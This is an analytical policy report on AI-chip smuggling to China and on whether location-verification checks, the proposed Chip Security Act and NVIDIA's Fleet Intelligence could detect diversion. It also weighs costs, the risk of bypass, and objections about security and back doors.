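Estimates of total smuggling are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's computing power. NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware that the diversion found in recent court cases was less than half of one per cent, and called smuggling a "nonfactor". But court cases cover only the smuggling that prosecutors have found. Epoch AI counted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips in indictments and press investigations, without including undetected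 smuggling.

### What would a location check have caught?

If every exported chip had to answer a timed challenge within a month of delivery, a relabelled chip that ended up in Shenzhen would answer too slowly or not at all, and the agency would know which sale to investigate. The check would also have exposed the replica servers that smugglers allegedly showed to inspectors, because a replica with a copied serial number on its label still couldn't sign the challenge.

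The check would reveal nothing while the chips were in transit. American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in selected high-risk shipments to cover that stage, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

| Scheme | Would a location check expose it? |
|---|---|
| Relabelled chips sent to China | Yes, after the deadline for their first reply |
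| Shell company in Malaysia sends servers on | Yes, unless it has extracted the keys |
| Replica servers shown to inspectors | Yes, unless it has extracted the keys |
| Chips bought in the United States, then smuggled out | Only if domestic chips are also checked |
| Chips smuggled before the checks began | No |
| Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia | No |

Some owners of restricted chips seem to take few precautions. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 374 of NVIDIA's recent Blackwell chips at network addresses registered in China. Their operators had left monitoring pages open to the internet, where anyone could read the chips' model names and unique identifiers. Lava cautioned that the chips might have been elsewhere, with their traffic passing through China, and that the finding didn't prove a violation. But if the chips were in China, even a fairly weak reporting requirement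 might have exposed them.

Chips bought inside the United States are a harder problem. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* notes that Chinese companies operating there may buy chips they couldn't import into China without a licence. The location rules now before Congress would not apply to chips in the United States, so a chip bought there and smuggled abroad might never have been enrolled in a checking system.

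### Renting chips abroad

Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. The servers they use there would all pass location checks.

Recent evidence suggests that Chinese developers have access to many restricted chips, but it does not show where those chips are. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using banned chips* describes a method from the independent group UnemploymentLabs. Before training, a developer fills a model with pseudo-random numbers, and the chip divides this work among its processing units. This leaves a statistical pattern in the finished model that depends on the number of units, which is 148 or 152 in Blackwell chips and 132 in the previous generation. The group found the Blackwell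 pattern in several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3.1. When it repeated the process with a different number of units, the match disappeared.

This method identifies the type of chip that trained a model but can't locate the chip. A location check can, but it provides no information about the model. Neither can distinguish a lawful rental from smuggling without records of who the customer was.

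The Commerce Department has therefore started to regulate customers. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, some shipments need a licence if the chips will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). Operators may also need a licence to start supplying such companies from chips they already have. The Korea Times reports that data centres serving customers from China and several other countries must identify their end users.

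A shell company can rent chips as easily as it can buy them, so this rule depends on cloud companies checking their customers and on investigators checking the cloud companies. An embedded control could confirm how many chips an operator has, which would make it harder to leave some out of the accounts, but it couldn't confirm who was paying to use them.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require a location or inventory check on advanced AI chips sold abroad. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that support grew in November after Huang admitted an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, which fuelled a push in both parties for stricter controls.

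As of 5 December 2026 the Act is not law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Scott, the last lawmaker who had to agree before negotiators could add the Act to the annual defence bill, agreed on 3 December. Congressional leaders had not yet released the bill's final text, and both chambers still have to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

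The same package includes two related measures. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access by Chinese companies. The Match Act covers chip-making equipment. A separate Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over rentals.

Eastland's sources said the negotiators had changed the bills very little. The text that Huizenga proposed in June therefore gives a good idea of what the Chip Security Act would do, though the final wording may differ. It lists several acceptable methods:

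- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from a reliable company, usually American, that it still controls all the chips, including during repair and disposal
- ping-based location verification
- any other method that gives the Commerce Department "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The department could choose different methods for different regions and customers. An American cloud company in Malaysia might only have to vouch for its own chips, while an unfamiliar local company might have to accept location checks. A data centre without internet access could use audits instead. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random. An operator who knows the date can bring chips back for the visit, so the department's regulations should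 require surprise visits.

The duty to report problems has weakened. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the original bill as requiring exporters to report any credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. Under the June text, the final regulations "may include" a duty to report when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip has not been diverted. Companies would first have a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. Some delay is fair to owners with broken equipment, but a smuggler could use a long repair period to move the rest of a shipment.

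The June text of the Act doesn't require kill switches, but it doesn't forbid them either, and it leaves the department's other powers intact. CAIS Action Fund overstates the text when it answers fears about kill switches by saying that the Act "explicitly forbids" them. The text also doesn't direct the department to require location checks that need new hardware, so the first checks will probably use software and firmware on existing designs.

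If the president signed the June text at the end of 2026, the department would have until late September 2027 to propose regulations and until the end of that year to put them into effect. A review of possible improvements would be due a year later, and the department could take another two years to require any of them. Some stronger protections might therefore not be required until the end of 2030, by which time a chip sold in 2027 would have finished its expected three years of service.

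The review would have to estimate the cost of tampering with the chips or getting around the checks "at scale", which is the figure an agency most needs to judge whether a bypass would be worthwhile. However, the department could publish the review as much as a year after the first checks became compulsory, and it may put some findings in a classified annex.

### Foster's proposal for licences

Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsors the Act, plans a bill that would go further by making chips verify a licence. A smuggled chip can keep working without responding to a location check, but it couldn't keep working after its licence expired unless its new owner had defeated the control.

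A licence would also give smugglers a much stronger reason to attack the chip. At present they can simply leave the reporting software off. If the chip stopped working without a licence, they would have to break the licence check, and a flaw in its firmware could let every smuggler do so easily. NVIDIA's mining limiter, which ended in a class break, shows that the danger is realistic.

Honest customers would also face a new risk, because a lost connection, a mistake at the licensing office or a change of American policy could stop a data centre in Malaysia. Some customers might accept this in return for better chips, but others might buy from Chinese suppliers. For a similar reason, the June text would let the Commerce Department waive the location rules if foreign chips without such controls had become widely available and the rules placed an undue burden on American companies.

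### Ping-based checks or inspectors?

CSET compared five ways of finding out where a chip is: inspecting it in person, having the owner mail it in, inspecting it by video, using inventory software and geolocating it. It judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based location checks met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. For example, Avellar and Grunewald point out that an owner could use AI to fake a video feed.

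The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios and compared the cost of each method with the number of diverted chips it was expected to find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario. CSET still recommends adding a small number of inspections to a ping-based system.

By a rough calculation, the ping-based system does well because it costs less per chip than site visits. If the United States has exported two million chips, the servers would cost $12.5 million a year at Avellar and Grunewald's highest estimate, or about $6 per chip, and could check each chip every day. If a visit to a site with 1,000 chips costs $20,000, a yearly visit costs $20 per chip. The ping-based system would therefore be better value as long as it found at least 31 per cent of the diverted chips that inspectors would find.

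The result depends on the number of chips, because most of the servers' cost is fixed. With these figures, the two methods would cost the same for 625,000 chips, and inspections would be cheaper for fewer. CSET's unanimous result presumably reflects large numbers of chips, expensive visits or both. The comparison also depends on how often smugglers can fake a reply, which nobody has measured in an adversarial test.

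The two methods work best in sequence. A failed ping identifies a site worth visiting, and the visit can establish whether the chips are missing, broken or just behind a firewall. This matters for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, because it is short of staff. The bureau currently finds smugglers through trade data, intelligence, tips, voluntary disclosures and overseas visits. Ping-based checks would regularly give it leads from places where nobody has offered a tip.

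### What protects Fleet Intelligence from its users?

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that some foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, will have to use its previously optional Fleet Intelligence service to show Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where. According to CBS News, NVIDIA also said it would check customers' sites after delivery.

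CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026) explains that the signed readings include network delays and each chip's power use and temperature. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, roughly a sixth of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled to China.

The chip's signature doesn't prove that a reading was true, because the customer installs the software and controls the computer it runs on. If that software measures the network delay and passes the figure to the chip, a customer who alters the software can get a false figure signed.

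The system is much safer if NVIDIA's server measures the delays, as a landmark server does in delay-based verification. According to CafeF, the program collects the delays at the data centre before the chip signs the data. If NVIDIA relies only on those measurements, the system is less secure.

A customer can also remove the software. NVIDIA's main protection is commercial, since a cloud company that stops reporting could lose access to the next generation of chips. That should matter to a company that plans to stay in business, but much less to a shell company set up to make one large purchase. NVIDIA may also have no direct contact with a buyer three sales down the chain. To notice that such a buyer's chips had stopped reporting, NVIDIA would need a list of every chip it had sold and when each was due to report.

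### Is it enough to raise smugglers' costs?

Supporters of location checks accept that some smugglers will get around them. AI Frontiers argues that even an insecure check could give officials an early sign of suspicious activity, so they could act faster and catch more smugglers. Feldgoise expects the added costs to deter some smuggling but says it is impossible to know how much.

The argument is strongest for smugglers who send many shipments. Suppose a ring sends 1,000 chips at a time, and officials have a 5 per cent chance of discovering each shipment. On average, they will catch the ring on its 20th shipment. If a location check raises the chance to 30 per cent, they will catch it on the third or fourth. Officials would still miss seven shipments in ten, but the ring would send about five-sixths fewer chips, as long as officials act promptly and the ring doesn't start again under another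 name.

The same system would be nearly useless against a state that needed only one secret cluster, because the cluster would have a 70 per cent chance of escaping detection. A check that is too weak for a treaty can still be worth having for an export agency, because the agency gets many chances to catch a smuggler.

The calculation assumes that each shipment faces a new risk. A ring that has found a reliable bypass can use it every time, so its later shipments would be no more likely to fail than its first. The agency would then depend on tips, intelligence and inspections, as it does now.

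### Untested, insecure or a back door?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including NVIDIA, opposed the Act in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Companies could reasonably object to being legally required to run a security system at thousands of foreign sites before anyone knew how often it would fail.

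The claim that the requirements may be infeasible now looks weak. Foster said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. By the end of November, the company was requiring some customers to use its own version. But "untested" is still fair if it means not tested against owners trying to cheat. The best reply to the association would be to run that test before the regulations take effect, and there should be time to do so in 2027.

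Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues against tracking more broadly. He says that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it, that a tracking system would create new targets for hackers, and that honest companies would bear most of the cost while smugglers carried on. Rentals in Johor show that he is right on the first point. He also says that smugglers could easily route pings through other networks. That would fool a system that relied on internet addresses, but not one that timed replies, because rerouting can't make a reply arrive sooner.

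His concern about hackers has some support. The monitoring pages that Lava found came from a widely used NVIDIA tool. Lava also found a serious flaw in the tool that let outsiders crash the monitoring. NVIDIA has fixed the flaw. The tool doesn't verify locations, but it shows how software for managing chips can expose them. A government register of the location and user of every exported chip, which the June text would allow, would be an even more attractive target for spies.

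TRT World reports that other security specialists think the risk is manageable and that location checks need not compromise the chip or its owner's secrets. A simple check only has to sign a random number, which doesn't require access to the customer's data. The danger grows if the same software can also change the chip's settings or install updates. Designers can limit the risk by denying the location program these powers and letting outside experts examine its code.

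China's cybersecurity regulator suspects a back door, despite NVIDIA's denials. A program that only reports can't shut down a chip, but the regulator can't verify the company's promises about secret parts of the design, and the American government could require a later update to do more. Foster's proposal gives Beijing a concrete reason to think that remote control might follow reporting.

The objection matters even though the United States is trying to keep its best chips out of China, because the Commerce Department has approved the sale of about 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, including NVIDIA H200s. Eastland reports, however, that NVIDIA has stopped selling licensed H200s there. Governments elsewhere may also dislike equipment that sends information to Washington. An open-source program that could not change anything on the chip would address some of their concerns, but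 it would still tell a foreign government where their data centres were.

### When a passed check misleads

A location check could do harm if officials treated a pass as proof that the chip's owner was obeying the rules. The June text calls for the Commerce Department to consider whether countries should get easier access to chips that carry security mechanisms. Supporters see this as a benefit because reliable checks could let American companies sell more chips abroad.

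But the total number of smuggled chips can grow even as checks reduce the rate of smuggling, if the department allows more sales in response. If 5 per cent of 100,000 chips sold to a country go missing, smugglers obtain 5,000. If location checks cut the rate to 2 per cent and the department then allows sales of 300,000, smugglers obtain 6,000.

Investigators could also start to neglect sites that pass. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 foreign data centres, 50 are diverting chips. Forty of these are careless and fail the check, while the other ten fake their replies and pass. If inspectors visit only the sites that fail, they will never find those ten, which probably belong to the richest and most capable smugglers. If they also visited a random tenth of the 960 sites that pass, they would have about a 65 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the ten.

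The few inspections CSET recommends should therefore include some sites with perfect records. Inspectors there should count the chips and ask to see the customer accounts, because a data centre that has kept every chip in Johor may still be renting them to a company that isn't allowed to use them.
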